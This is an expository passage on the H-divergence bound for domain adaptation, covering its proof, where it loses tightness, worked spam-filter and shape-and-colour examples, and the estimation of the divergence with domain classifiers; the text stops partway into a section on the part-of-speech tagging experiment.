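# The H-divergence bound on target error and its joint-error term

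## What question does the bound answer, and what does it say?

The H-divergence bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory, the field that studies how well a classifier's results on its training data predict its results on new data. It concerns domain adaptation, where a classifier learns from one source of data and is then used on another. The theorem says that the classifier's error in the new setting is at most the sum of its error in the old setting, a distance between the two sets of inputs, and the error of the best single classifier for both settings together. People who need the bound rarely have the data to compute this last term, called the joint error.

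Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) gave the theorem its standard form in *A theory of learning from different domains*, and used a spam filter to introduce the problem. An email provider has a large collection of messages from its current users, who have marked each one as spam or not. It also has messages from a new user, but these are unmarked. The provider wants to know whether a filter trained on the current users' mail will work for the new user.

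There is some reason to hope so, since people mostly agree on what spam is. But every user receives different mail, and the usual guarantees of learning theory assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes someone who trains a filter on a company mailbox, copies the settings to a home computer, and finds private mail in the spam folder, because the filter has hardly ever seen a private message.

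### The setting

A small invented mailbox illustrates the definitions. The filter's only input is a score from 1 to 5 for how promotional each message's wording is. The table gives the share of mail at each score.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing users | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| New user | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A *domain* consists of a distribution D over inputs and a *labelling function* f, which gives the probability that an input has label 1 (here, spam). The existing users form the source domain, with distribution D_S and labelling function f_S, and the new user is the target domain, with D_T and f_T. Suppose the existing users regard messages with scores 4 and 5 as spam, while the new user, who likes shop offers, objects only to those with score 5. Then f_S is 1 at score 4 and f_T is 0 there. A labelling function can also take values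 between 0 and 1. If seven in ten messages with score 4 were spam, it would be 0.7 at that score.

A *hypothesis* h is a classifier, a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every input, and the *hypothesis class* H is the set of classifiers from which the learner chooses. For the mailbox, let H contain the threshold rules "spam if the score is at least t". The *source error* of a classifier is its average distance from the source labels,

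ε_S(h) = E[ |h(x) − f_S(x)| ], with x drawn from D_S,

and the target error ε_T(h) is the same thing with D_T and f_T. When labels are certain, this is just the probability of a mistake. The rule "at least 4" has source error 0. Its target error is 0.3, because it throws away every message of the new user that scores 4.

Learning theory measures how flexible H is by its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three points (not all on one line) in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in every way, so their VC dimension is 3. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1 because no rule of the form "at least t" accepts a lower score and rejects a higher one. Some classes with only one adjustable number have infinite VC dimension, such as classifiers built from a sine wave of variable frequency.

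When the training and test data come from one domain, a finite VC dimension is enough for a guarantee. Redko and colleagues restate a standard result which implies that, if H has VC dimension 3 and the learner has 10,000 labelled messages, then with 95% probability the true error of every classifier in H is at most about 0.12 above its error on the sample. This guarantee covers further mail to the same users but not mail to anyone else.

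One common way to bridge the gap is to assume *covariate shift*. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) defines this as the case where each input has the same label probabilities in both domains and only the mix of inputs changes. The mailbox as described doesn't satisfy this assumption, but it would if the new user also objected to score 4. The H-divergence bound doesn't need the assumption, since it allows f_S and f_T to differ, but the bound is too high to be useful unless some classifier in H does well in both domains.

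### A first bound, and what is wrong with it

The 2010 journal article starts with a cruder result. It measures the distance between the input distributions by the L1 distance, also known as the variation divergence:

d_1(D_S, D_T) = 2 sup_B |Pr_S[B] − Pr_T[B]|.

Here B ranges over all measurable sets of inputs, and "sup" stands for the largest value that the difference reaches or approaches. For any classifier h,

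ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d_1(D_S, D_T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }.

The last term is the average difference between the two labelling functions, under whichever input distribution makes it smaller.

The proof goes from source error to target error in two steps. The first step keeps the source inputs but replaces the source labels with target labels, which changes the error by at most the average difference between the labels on source inputs. The second step keeps the target labels and replaces the source inputs with target inputs, which changes the error by at most d_1, the total difference between the two input densities. Reversing the order averages the label difference over target inputs instead, so the bound can use the smaller of the two averages.

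In the mailbox, scores 2 and 4 together make up 0.2 of the old users' mail and 0.6 of the new user's. No other set shows a bigger gap, so d_1 is 0.8. The labels differ only at score 4, which has a share of 0.1 in the source. For the rule "at least 4" the ceiling is therefore 0 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, against a real target error of 0.3. (Half of d_1 would actually do in this theorem. Only the places where the target has more mail than the source can push the error up, and they account for half of the total difference. That still leaves a ceiling of 0.5.)

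Ben-David and colleagues object to the L1 distance on two grounds. One is that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples if the distributions may be anything. Real messages are long, and two samples of them may well have no message in common. The set of messages in the first sample then has a share of 1 in that sample and 0 in the other, so the measured distance is 2, the maximum, even if both samples came from the same person. *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, 2004) cites a result by Batu and co-authors on the sample size needed. With n possible inputs, every test is very likely to miss the difference between some pair of distributions at least 1/3 apart, unless the samples grow to the order of n^(2/3). With infinitely many possible inputs, no fixed sample size is enough.

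The other objection is that the L1 distance counts sets on which no classifier in H could go wrong. Kifer and colleagues give an example of two distributions over the real numbers that are 0.2 apart but differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. One way to get such a pair is to take the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, remove those numbers, and spread their share evenly over the rest. The probability that two threshold rules disagree then differs between the two distributions by at most one part in a billion. Similarly, the L1 distance in the mailbox example comes from scores 2 and 4 taken together, although no two threshold rules disagree on exactly those scores.

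### The bound

The remedy is to look only at sets that the hypothesis class can pick out. Write I(h) for the set of inputs that h labels 1. The *H-divergence* is

d_H(D_S, D_T) = 2 sup_{h in H} |Pr_S[I(h)] − Pr_T[I(h)]|.

The H-divergence is never larger than the L1 distance, and finite unlabelled samples are enough to estimate it when H has finite VC dimension. How much of the difference between two distributions it detects depends on H. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that the divergence is zero for every pair of distributions if H contains only the constant classifiers "always 0" and "always 1", and equals the L1 distance if H contains every measurable classifier.

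The bound needs a variant of this. What matters for error is where two classifiers disagree, so the *HΔH-divergence* uses the disagreement sets of pairs in H:

d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) = 2 sup_{h, h′ in H} |Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|.

For threshold rules, the disagreement sets are intervals. In the mailbox, the rules "at least 4" and "at least 5" disagree only on mail with score 4, which makes up 0.1 of the source mail and 0.3 of the target mail. This gap of 0.2 is the largest for any interval, so the HΔH-divergence is 0.4. The plain H-divergence is 0.2, because the source and target shares of any threshold set differ by at most 0.1.

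That leaves the labels. The *ideal joint hypothesis* h* is the classifier in H with the smallest sum of source error and target error, and the *joint error* λ is that sum:

λ = min_{h in H} [ ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ] = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

In the mailbox example, h* is the rule "score at least 5". It makes no mistakes on the new user's mail and misclassifies the 10% of the old users' mail that scores 4, so λ is 0.1.

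The theorem is that for every h in H,

**ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ.**

For the rule "at least 4", the bound is 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which happens to equal the rule's target error. The bound isn't always this tight. If the new user also objected to score 4, λ would be 0 and the rule would make no mistakes, but the bound would still be 0.2. Because the bound holds for every h in H, the provider can choose a filter after looking at the data and still apply the bound to it.

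The first term is the filter's error on the old users' mail. Estimating it requires labelled source messages, which the provider has plenty of. The second term is the largest difference between the old mail and the new in how often any two classifiers in H disagree. It involves no labels, so unlabelled messages from both domains are enough to estimate it. Ben-David and colleagues therefore state the theorem with an estimated divergence plus an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow.

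The joint error, by contrast, contains ε_T(h*), the error of a classifier on the new user's mail. Measuring it requires labels from the new user, which the provider lacks. In their overview of adaptation bounds, Redko and colleagues note that this bound has a term that cannot be estimated. The L1 bound had the same problem, since its last term compares f_S with f_T, and knowing f_T also requires target labels.

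### Where the bound came from, and a stray factor of two

Kifer and colleagues introduced the distance before the bound existed, to detect changes in a stream of data, such as the measured strengths of metal beams leaving a factory. They let the user choose a family A of sets to watch, for instance intervals, and defined the *A-distance* as twice the largest change in probability of any set in the family. In 2006, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, took the family of sets from the hypothesis class and used the distance in a bound on target error. Their test case was a program that tags words by part of speech, trained on financial news and then used on biomedical abstracts. This version of the bound assumed one labelling rule for both domains and used the full H-divergence, where the later version uses half the HΔH-divergence. It already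 included the joint error through an assumption that the labelling rule was "λ-close" to H, meaning that some classifier in H had a combined error of at most λ.

A year later, in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues gave each domain its own labelling function and restated the theorem in its present form, with what they called a "small correction". The 2010 journal article grew out of these two conference papers. Later authors often date the 2006 paper to 2007 and the 2007 paper to 2008. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) still uses the theorem as the starting point for its own bound.

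Papers also differ on whether the definition of the divergence includes a factor of 2. Kifer and colleagues include it, as do the 2006, 2007 and 2010 papers, so the divergence runs from 0 to 2 and the bound takes half of it. Kifer and colleagues also give the range of the L1 distance as 0 to 1, although their own formula for it goes up to 2. Zhao and colleagues drop the 2 as inessential but keep the ½ in the bound. Taken literally, that combination makes the bound false. In the mailbox example, with large samples, it would put the ceiling at 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, below the true error of 0.3. Other papers use the *discrepancy distance*, which for classification error is already half the HΔH-divergence and so needs no ½. In any notation, the middle term should equal the largest change in the probability of a disagreement set, a number between 0 and 1.

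## Why is the bound true, and where does it lose precision?

The proof takes three lines. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the idea as a triangle inequality around the ideal joint hypothesis h*. The proof compares h with h* on target inputs, moves the comparison to source inputs, and then brings in the source labels.

### The proof

Let ε_T(h, h′) be the probability that the classifiers h and h′ assign different labels to an input drawn from the target, and let ε_S(h, h′) be the same probability on the source.

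If h gets a target input wrong and h* gets it right, the two disagree on it. Every mistake of h is therefore either a mistake of h* as well or a disagreement between them:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).

(Uncertain labels make no difference. On any input, the distance from h to the label is at most the distance from h to h* plus the distance from h* to the label, and averaging over inputs gives the same line.)

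The disagreement ε_T(h, h*) still concerns target inputs, but it no longer involves target labels. Since h and h* both belong to H, half the HΔH-divergence limits how much their disagreement can change between the domains:

ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T).

On the source, two classifiers can disagree on an input only if one of them is wrong about it, so

ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

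Substituting each line into the one before gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*),

and the last two terms add up to λ.

In the mailbox, h is "at least 4" and h* is "at least 5". The two rules disagree on 0.3 of the new user's mail, and because h* has a target error of 0, this is also the target error of h. They disagree on 0.1 of the old users' mail, and the half-divergence of 0.2 equals the gap between the two disagreements. The source errors, 0 for h and 0.1 for h*, add up to the source disagreement. All three lines hold with equality, so the bound equals the true error of 0.3.

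The joint error λ is thus the sum of two terms, ε_T(h*) from the triangle inequality on the target and ε_S(h*) from the one on the source. Ben-David and colleagues remark that λ has this form because classification error obeys the triangle inequality, and that other ways of measuring error lead to other forms. Squared error, for instance, doesn't obey it. The squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2, so a similar bound for squared error needs extra factors.

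The three-line proof does not use the fact that h* is the best joint classifier. Any g in H could take its place, and the bound would then contain ε_S(g) + ε_T(g); h* is the choice that minimizes this sum. The proof needs only that h* exists, but computing the bound's value requires knowing the errors of h*.

### What the triangle steps cost

When labels are certain, it is easy to say by how much each triangle inequality overshoots. On the target, the trouble comes from inputs that h gets right and h* gets wrong. Such an input counts once as an error of h* and once as a disagreement, although h made no mistake. On the source, the trouble comes from inputs that both classifiers get wrong, which count as two errors and no disagreement. Adding the slack in the exchange between domains gives the full account:

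bound − ε_T(h) = 2 Pr_T[h right, h* wrong] + 2 Pr_S[h and h* both wrong] + { ½ d_HΔH − [ε_T(h, h*) − ε_S(h, h*)] }.

The part in braces is the largest change in disagreement for any pair of classifiers, minus the change for the pair h and h*.

Shared mistakes on the source are common in practice, because some labels are too noisy for any classifier to get right. Suppose the new user had the same mail and the same tastes as the existing users, but one label in ten was wrong at random in both domains. The best rule would have an error of 0.1 in each domain, so λ would be 0.2. The divergence would be 0, so the bound for that rule would be 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. This is three times the rule's real target error, because the bound counts the noise once in the source error and twice in λ.

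Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, point out this factor of 3. In their extreme case, H contains a single classifier, and the bound is twice that classifier's source error plus its target error. This is at least three times the target error when the source error is at least as large as the target error. The paper prints this condition the wrong way round. They add that the factor can arise in more realistic cases, especially when the labelling function is far from every classifier in H.

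The triangle inequalities overshoot by at most 2λ in total, because the slack is at most 2ε_T(h*) on the target and at most 2ε_S(h*) on the source. If λ is 0, they are exact, and any remaining slack comes from the step that replaces the disagreement between h and h* on the target with their disagreement on the source.

### Why the divergence runs over pairs of classifiers

Suppose for a moment that one labelling function f gives every input a certain label and serves both domains. The difference between the target error and the source error of h is then the change in the probability of one set, the inputs on which h differs from f. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, write this as an identity:

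ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + [ε_T(h, f) − ε_S(h, f)].

This is an equality, so it loses no precision. But the term in brackets contains the target error, which nobody can compute without target labels. Mansour and colleagues conclude that, since f is unknown, the distance between the domains should cover the set on which any two classifiers in H differ. If f belongs to H, this is enough to limit the gap between the source and target errors to half the HΔH-divergence, without using the triangle inequality. If f lies outside H, h* replaces it, and the bound adds λ to account for the substitution.

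The divergence has to cover every pair of hypotheses because neither h nor h* can be fixed in advance. The learner picks h after seeing the data, and h* depends on target labels that the learner doesn't have.

The *symmetric-difference class* HΔH consists of all functions h ⊕ h′ with h and h′ in H, where ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR). Each function equals 1 on the disagreement set of h and h′, and 0 elsewhere. The HΔH-divergence is the H-divergence with HΔH in place of H.

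HΔH can pick out sets that H can't. If H consists of linear classifiers on the plane, each classifier picks out one side of a line, but two classifiers whose lines cross disagree on a pair of opposite wedges. If H contains the constant classifier 0, then HΔH contains all of H, because h ⊕ 0 = h, and the HΔH-divergence is at least as large as the H-divergence. HΔH still has finite VC dimension whenever H does, so finite samples are still enough to estimate the divergence.

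The 2006 proof of the original theorem, which uses the full d_H, contains an error. Ben-David and colleagues followed the same three lines, but in the exchange they used d_H to limit the change in the probability that h and h* disagree. d_H covers only the sets that a single classifier in H labels 1, and the set on which h and h* disagree is usually not one of them. Blitzer and colleagues identify the faulty inequality in a footnote to their corrected proof.

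It is easy to see how the mistake could go unnoticed. Let Z and Z′ be the sets that h and h′ label 1. The probability that the classifiers disagree is

Pr[Z] + Pr[Z′] − 2 Pr[Z and Z′].

The H-divergence limits how much Pr[Z] and Pr[Z′] can change between domains, but in general it doesn't limit the change in their overlap. For threshold rules, it doesn't need to, because one of the two sets always contains the other and the overlap is the smaller set. The probability of disagreement is then the difference between Pr[Z] and Pr[Z′]. Each of these can change by at most ½ d_H, so the disagreement can change by at most d_H. In the mailbox example, d_H and ½ d_HΔH are both 0.2, and the 2006 theorem gives the right answer, since it can fail only when there are at least two features.

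### The shape-and-colour example

Suppose each input is a picture of a circle or a square, in blue or red, and the label is 1 for squares and 0 for circles. In the source, all circles are blue and all squares are red. In the target, all four combinations of shape and colour are equally common.

| Picture | Source share | Target share | Label | Answer of the colour rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | ½ | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
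| Red square | ½ | ¼ | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle | 0 | ¼ | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square | 0 | ¼ | 1 | 0 |

Let H contain the rules that use one feature ("1 if square" and "1 if red"), their negations, and the constants "always 0" and "always 1". The colour rule, "1 if red", has zero source error. In the target it misclassifies every red circle and every blue square, so its target error is ½.

The 2006 theorem would rule this out. The shape rule is right about every picture in both domains, so λ = 0. In each domain, half the pictures are square and half are red, so every classifier in H assigns label 1 equally often in both domains, and d_H = 0. The colour rule has a source error of 0, so the theorem would put its target error at 0 or less.

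The corrected theorem's bound equals the target error in this example. The shape rule and the colour rule never disagree in the source, and they disagree on half the target. No pair of rules in H shows a larger change in disagreement, so the half-divergence is ½ and the bound is 0 + ½ + 0 = ½. The two rules disagree on the pictures whose shape and colour don't match. This set is the XOR of two rules in H, but no single rule in H picks it out. A domain classifier, trained to tell source pictures from target pictures, would therefore find no difference if it had to come from H, but one from HΔH could identify half the target pictures without mislabelling any source pictures.

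A classifier can therefore fail completely in a new setting even when λ is zero, meaning that some other classifier in H works perfectly in both settings. The colour rule failed because colour matched the right cue only in training. More source data would not have helped, since every source picture fits both rules. AI safety researchers call a related pattern in trained agents *goal misgeneralisation*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives the example of an agent that should go to the cheese but may learn to go to the corner, because both goals lead to mostly the same behaviour in training.

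The bound accounts for this kind of failure through the divergence, not the joint error. A small λ means only that H contains a classifier with low combined error on the two domains. The learner may not have found that classifier, and the divergence covers this risk. The example also satisfies covariate shift, since each kind of picture has the same label in both domains, so that assumption doesn't prevent the failure either.

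The bound depends on h only through its source error, so it is also ½ for the shape rule, although that rule makes no mistakes in the target. No valid bound could be lower with the same information, because the learner can't tell whether the true label is the shape or the colour. If it were the colour, the source labels and the unlabelled target pictures would be the same and λ would still be 0, but the shape rule would be wrong on half the target.

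### The price of covering every pair

In other cases the exchange does loosen the bound, because the divergence uses the pair of classifiers in H whose disagreement changes most between source and target, even if that pair has nothing to do with h and h*. In the mailbox example, the rule "everything is spam" has a source error of 0.6 and a target error of 0.8, and the bound gives 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. If we keep this rule fixed and let only the other classifier vary, the largest change in disagreement is 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the bound drops to 0.8, which is the true target error.

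The learner can fix h in this way because it knows which classifier it wants to use. One of Rosenfeld and Garg's main objections to the HΔH-divergence is that it covers every classifier in H when the user cares about only one. Their other objection is that "the true labeling function is never worst-case". In their drawing, a line separates all the source points from all the target points, so both the H-divergence and the HΔH-divergence are at their maximum and the bound is useless, whatever the labels are. For the bound to be accurate there, the true boundary would have to bend so that the trained classifier got every target point wrong, which they consider very unlikely. In one version of the drawing, fixing the classifier and allowing only straight-line alternatives reduces the largest change in disagreement from 1 to about ½. The bound that uses this smaller value is guaranteed only if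 the true labels are no worse than the worst straight line, which is an assumption about labels that the learner hasn't seen.

Another way to tighten the bound is to leave out bad classifiers. *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (2020) argues that taking the maximum over all of H makes the bound too large, because H includes classifiers that could never have low error. It restricts the maximum to classifiers whose source error is at most some number r.

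To see how much this can tighten the bound, suppose that the new user's mail differed from the old users' only at the low scores, with shares of 0.5, 0 and 0.1 at scores 1, 2 and 3. The shares at scores 4 and 5 stay at 0.1 and 0.3. The largest change in disagreement is then 0.3, for example between "at least 1" and "at least 2", which are both poor filters, with source errors of 0.6 and 0.4. The tastes are as before, so λ is still 0.1, and the bound for "at least 4" is 0 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, against a true target error of 0.1. With r = 0.2, only "at least 4" and "at least 5" remain. They disagree only on score 4, which is equally common in both domains, so the divergence is zero and the bound is 0.1, equal to the true target error.

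But r can't be set too low, because the proof still uses h*, which must be among the classifiers that remain. The paper guarantees this by requiring r to be larger than λ, since the source error of h* can't exceed λ. It calls the condition mild, and it probably is when there is good reason to think λ is small. However, someone who doesn't know λ can't check the condition, and if r is too small, the lower figure may not be a valid bound.

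The bound can become useless when the domains differ in something irrelevant. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a network trained to tell cats from dogs on photos whose top-left pixel is always red, then shown a photo in which that pixel is yellow. Suppose H contains both the rule "cat" and the rule "cat, with the answer reversed when the pixel is yellow". These rules agree on every training photo and disagree on every photo with a yellow pixel. If all the new photos have a yellow pixel, the half-divergence is 1, so the bound on target error is at least 1 for every classifier, including the correct one. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that a small divergence is too strong a condition, and that it "seems virtually never to be satisfied" in the cases people care about.

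Their alternative is to consider classifiers that each depend on a few features, and to require that the two domains have the same joint distribution over the features used by h or by the true labelling function. All other features may change in any way. The guarantee then holds for the plain rule "cat", which ignores the pixel, but not for the reversing rule, which uses it. The same condition separates the two rules in the shape-and-colour example. The shape rule and the labels both depend only on shape, which has the same distribution in both domains. The colour rule uses colour while the labels depend on shape, so the condition applies to the joint distribution of shape and colour, which has changed.

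This is more informative than the single figure of ½ for both rules, but it relies on knowing which features determine the labels. We can't tell from the source pictures whether that is shape or colour. Aaronson and colleagues argue that learners should prefer classifiers that use few features. That preference rules out the reversing rule, which uses two features when one is enough, but not the colour rule, which uses only one.

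They also prove a version for arbitrary labels, with h* replacing the true labelling function. If the domains match on the features that h and h* use, then with enough training data the target error of h is at most the smallest source error in the class, plus λ, plus a small allowance for sampling. The proof again uses h* and a triangle inequality in each domain. Replacing the target disagreement between h and h* with their source disagreement now adds no error, because the disagreement depends only on features whose distribution is the same in both domains, but λ remains in the bound. If the match is only approximate, this replacement multiplies the error instead of adding to it. If every event on those features with more than a negligible probability in the target is at least r times as probable in the source, the smallest source error and λ are both divided by r.

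## How is the divergence estimated from unlabelled data?

To estimate the divergence from unlabelled mail, the email provider can train a *domain classifier* to predict whether a message came from the existing users or the new one, rather than whether it is spam. The estimated divergence is zero if the classifier does no better than guessing, and close to the maximum of 2 if it is nearly always right.

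### From mistakes to a distance

The procedure starts with m source inputs and m target inputs. Every source input gets the label 0 and every target input the label 1. A learner then looks for the classifier g in H that predicts these labels with the fewest mistakes. A mistake is either a source input that g labels 1 or a target input that g labels 0. Each domain supplies half the inputs, so the share of mistakes is

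err(g) = ½ (Pr_S[I(g)] + 1 − Pr_T[I(g)]),

where Pr_S and Pr_T now stand for shares of the two samples. Rearranging gives

Pr_T[I(g)] − Pr_S[I(g)] = 1 − 2 err(g).

The H-divergence is twice the largest difference of this kind. The domain classifier with the fewest mistakes therefore picks out the set on which the two samples differ most, and the divergence between the samples, written with a hat, is

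**d̂_H = 2 (1 − 2 min err(g)).**

Ben-David and colleagues prove this as a lemma in the 2010 article, for classes that contain the reverse of each of their classifiers. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, work through the proof and show where that condition is necessary. The divergence uses the absolute difference between the two shares, and reversing g flips the sign of that difference. Without the reversed classifiers, the search could miss a set that is more common in the source than in the target.

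Researchers cannot be sure they have found the best domain classifier, so they put the error of the one they trained into the same formula and call the result the *proxy A-distance*.

| Domain classifier's error | Proxy A-distance | Half of it, as in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

When the domain classifier's error is 0.25 or lower, the bound on target error is at least 0.5, whatever the other two terms are. A spam filter that guesses at random has a target error of 0.5, so the bound doesn't guarantee that a trained filter will do better than guessing.

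The class that supplies the domain classifier determines which divergence the procedure estimates. In the mailbox example, the best threshold rule for telling the mailboxes apart has an error of 0.45. One such rule is "new user if the score is at least 2", which misclassifies 0.8 of the old users' mail and 0.1 of the new user's. The formula turns 0.45 into 0.2, the H-divergence. The rule "new user if the score is exactly 4" has an error of 0.4, which gives an HΔH-divergence of 0.4. With no restriction on the class, the best rule is "new user if the score is 2 or 4". Its error of 0.3 gives 0.8, the L1 distance. The bound needs the HΔH-divergence, so the domain classifier has to come from the disagreement sets of the spam filters and not from the filters themselves.

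### How many inputs are enough?

The formula gives the divergence between two samples, but the bound uses the divergence between the distributions they were drawn from. Linear classifiers on 1,600 word counts have VC dimension 1,601, so one of them can separate almost any 800 messages from almost any other 800. If both batches came from the same mailbox, the true divergence would be 0, but the estimate would be 2.

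Ben-David and colleagues limit this gap with a result they adapted from Kifer and colleagues. If H has VC dimension d, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

d_H(D_S, D_T) ≤ d̂_H + 4 √( (d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ).

The full theorem contains the same correction for HΔH, with 2d in place of d. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

**ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂_HΔH + 4 √( (2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ) + λ.**

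The threshold rules in the mailbox example have VC dimension d = 1. At 95% confidence, their correction is about 0.27 with 5,000 unlabelled messages from each domain, and 0.1 with about 42,000. For the linear classifier with VC dimension 1,601, 5,000 inputs per domain give a correction of about 9.7, far above the maximum possible error of 1. Reducing that correction to 0.1 takes about 98 million inputs per domain.

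The lemma's correction applies to the whole divergence, but the bound uses only half the divergence, so half the correction is enough. This reduces the correction from 9.7 to 4.9 and the number of inputs needed from 98 million to 23 million. The formula is even less useful for neural networks because, as Sicilia and colleagues remark, their VC dimension is usually larger than the number of samples.

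The guarantee has to hold for every pair of distributions, so a particular estimate may be much more accurate than guaranteed. Ben-David and colleagues relied on this in their experiment with product reviews, which had 1,600 features and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per domain. They dropped the correction, reasoning that the unlabelled samples were large. By their formula, the correction would have been about 9, and they also wrote that they had far too little data for the theorem to give meaningful numbers.

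### Where the factor of two comes from

The 2d in the theorem relies on the claim that the VC dimension of HΔH is at most twice that of H. To support this, Ben-David and colleagues argue that a linear threshold network with two hidden units can represent the XOR of any two classifiers in H. That is true when H consists of linear classifiers, but the theorem covers any H with finite VC dimension.

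The claim holds for threshold rules. Their disagreement sets are intervals, which can pick out every subset of two points but not of three, because any interval containing the outer two points also contains the middle one. The claim fails for some other classes. Suppose there are only five inputs, numbered 1 to 5, and describe each classifier by the set of inputs it labels 1. Let H consist of {3, 4, 5} and every set of at most two inputs except {4, 5}.

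This class has VC dimension 2. It can label inputs 1 and 2 in all four ways, but it can't label any three inputs in all eight ways. That would require a classifier that labels all three inputs 1, and the only one in H that labels three inputs 1 is {3, 4, 5}. But no classifier in H labels 4 and 5 with 1 and 3 with 0, since {4, 5} is missing. HΔH contains all 32 sets of inputs. For instance, {4, 5} is the XOR of {4} and {5}, and the full set is the XOR of {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. HΔH therefore has VC dimension 5, which is more than twice that of H.

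A counting argument shows how far the ratio can go. Suppose HΔH can label m points in all 2^m ways. Each labelling is the XOR of two labellings from H, so H must supply at least 2^m pairs. Sauer's lemma, which *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011) restates, limits the number of labellings that a class of VC dimension d can produce on m points to the number of ways of choosing at most d of them. When d is at most half of m, that number is at most 2^(m·b(d/m)), where

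b(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

is the binary entropy. Squaring gives the number of pairs, so 2m·b(d/m) must be at least m, and b(d/m) at least ½. The entropy reaches ½ when p is about 0.11, so m can be at most about 9.09 times d. *Some model-theoretic consequences of high-arity uniform convergence, part I* (2026) proves the result with this constant, and *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) quotes a rounder factor of 10.

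The sampling term in the theorem doesn't depend on the claim. Proofs of such guarantees use the VC dimension only to limit the number of ways a class can label the 2m sampled inputs. For H that number is at most about (2m)^d. For HΔH it is at most the square of this, (2m)^(2d), whose logarithm is the 2d ln(2m) in the formula. So the term is correct for every H of finite VC dimension, although the published reason is wrong. Replacing 2d with 9.09d would needlessly raise the correction in the example from 9.7 to 20.7.

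### Why the estimate is too low

A trained domain classifier tends to underestimate the divergence, which can make the upper bound on target error false. An overestimate would leave the bound valid.

The formula uses the smallest error that any domain classifier in H can reach. Ben-David and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that even approximating this error is NP-hard for linear classifiers, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P equals NP. They instead minimised a convex loss, which is never smaller than the number of mistakes and can be minimised with standard methods. The classifier that minimises this loss may make more mistakes than the best one. If the best domain classifier has an error of 0.1 and the trained one has an error of 0.2, half the estimated distance is 0.6 when it should be 0.8, and the bound is 0.2 too low.

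Searching H instead of HΔH also lowers the estimate. In the mailbox example, someone who already filters with threshold rules would naturally use one as the domain classifier too. This gives a distance of 0.2 instead of 0.4, which puts the supposed upper bound for the filter "at least 4" below its real target error. In the shape-and-colour example, the distance falls from 1 to 0.

Ben-David and colleagues warned in 2006 that their approximation doesn't give a valid upper bound on the target error. In 2010 they wrote that their estimate is a lower bound on d̂_H, which is itself a lower bound on d̂_HΔH, whereas the theorem needs an upper bound. They used the estimate anyway because it requires only an ordinary learning algorithm for H.

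A high estimate is therefore more trustworthy than a low one. If a linear domain classifier separates the two samples without a mistake, the divergence between the samples is certainly 2. A low proxy A-distance may mean that the domains are alike, or only that the domain classifier is poor.

For linear classifiers, one can search a class that contains HΔH. Each classifier compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, so two classifiers disagree where one sum is above its threshold and the other is below. At those inputs, multiplying the two differences between sum and threshold gives a negative number, and this product is a quadratic function of the features. A linear domain classifier that also receives the squares and pairwise products of the features can therefore represent every disagreement set. With 1,600 features, however, there are about 1.3 million squares and products,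 so the sampling correction becomes far larger, and finding the best classifier is no easier.

Rosenfeld and Garg's method keeps the user's classifier fixed and searches for the classifier that disagrees with it most, so it also depends on training to find that second classifier. *ODD* (2025) compares this method with a variant that accounts for how much the domains overlap. Both methods predict a lower limit on target accuracy, and each method's limit held in 89 of 94 cases. Five misses in 94 is about the number expected if each prediction held with 95% probability.

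### Does the distance predict the error?

An estimated distance that is too low for the bound to hold could still be useful for comparing domains. In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues tested this on the part-of-speech tagger trained on financial news and applied to biomedical abstracts. They had 100 tagged sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, about 2,500 words, and estimated the distance from 500,000 untagged words in each domain.

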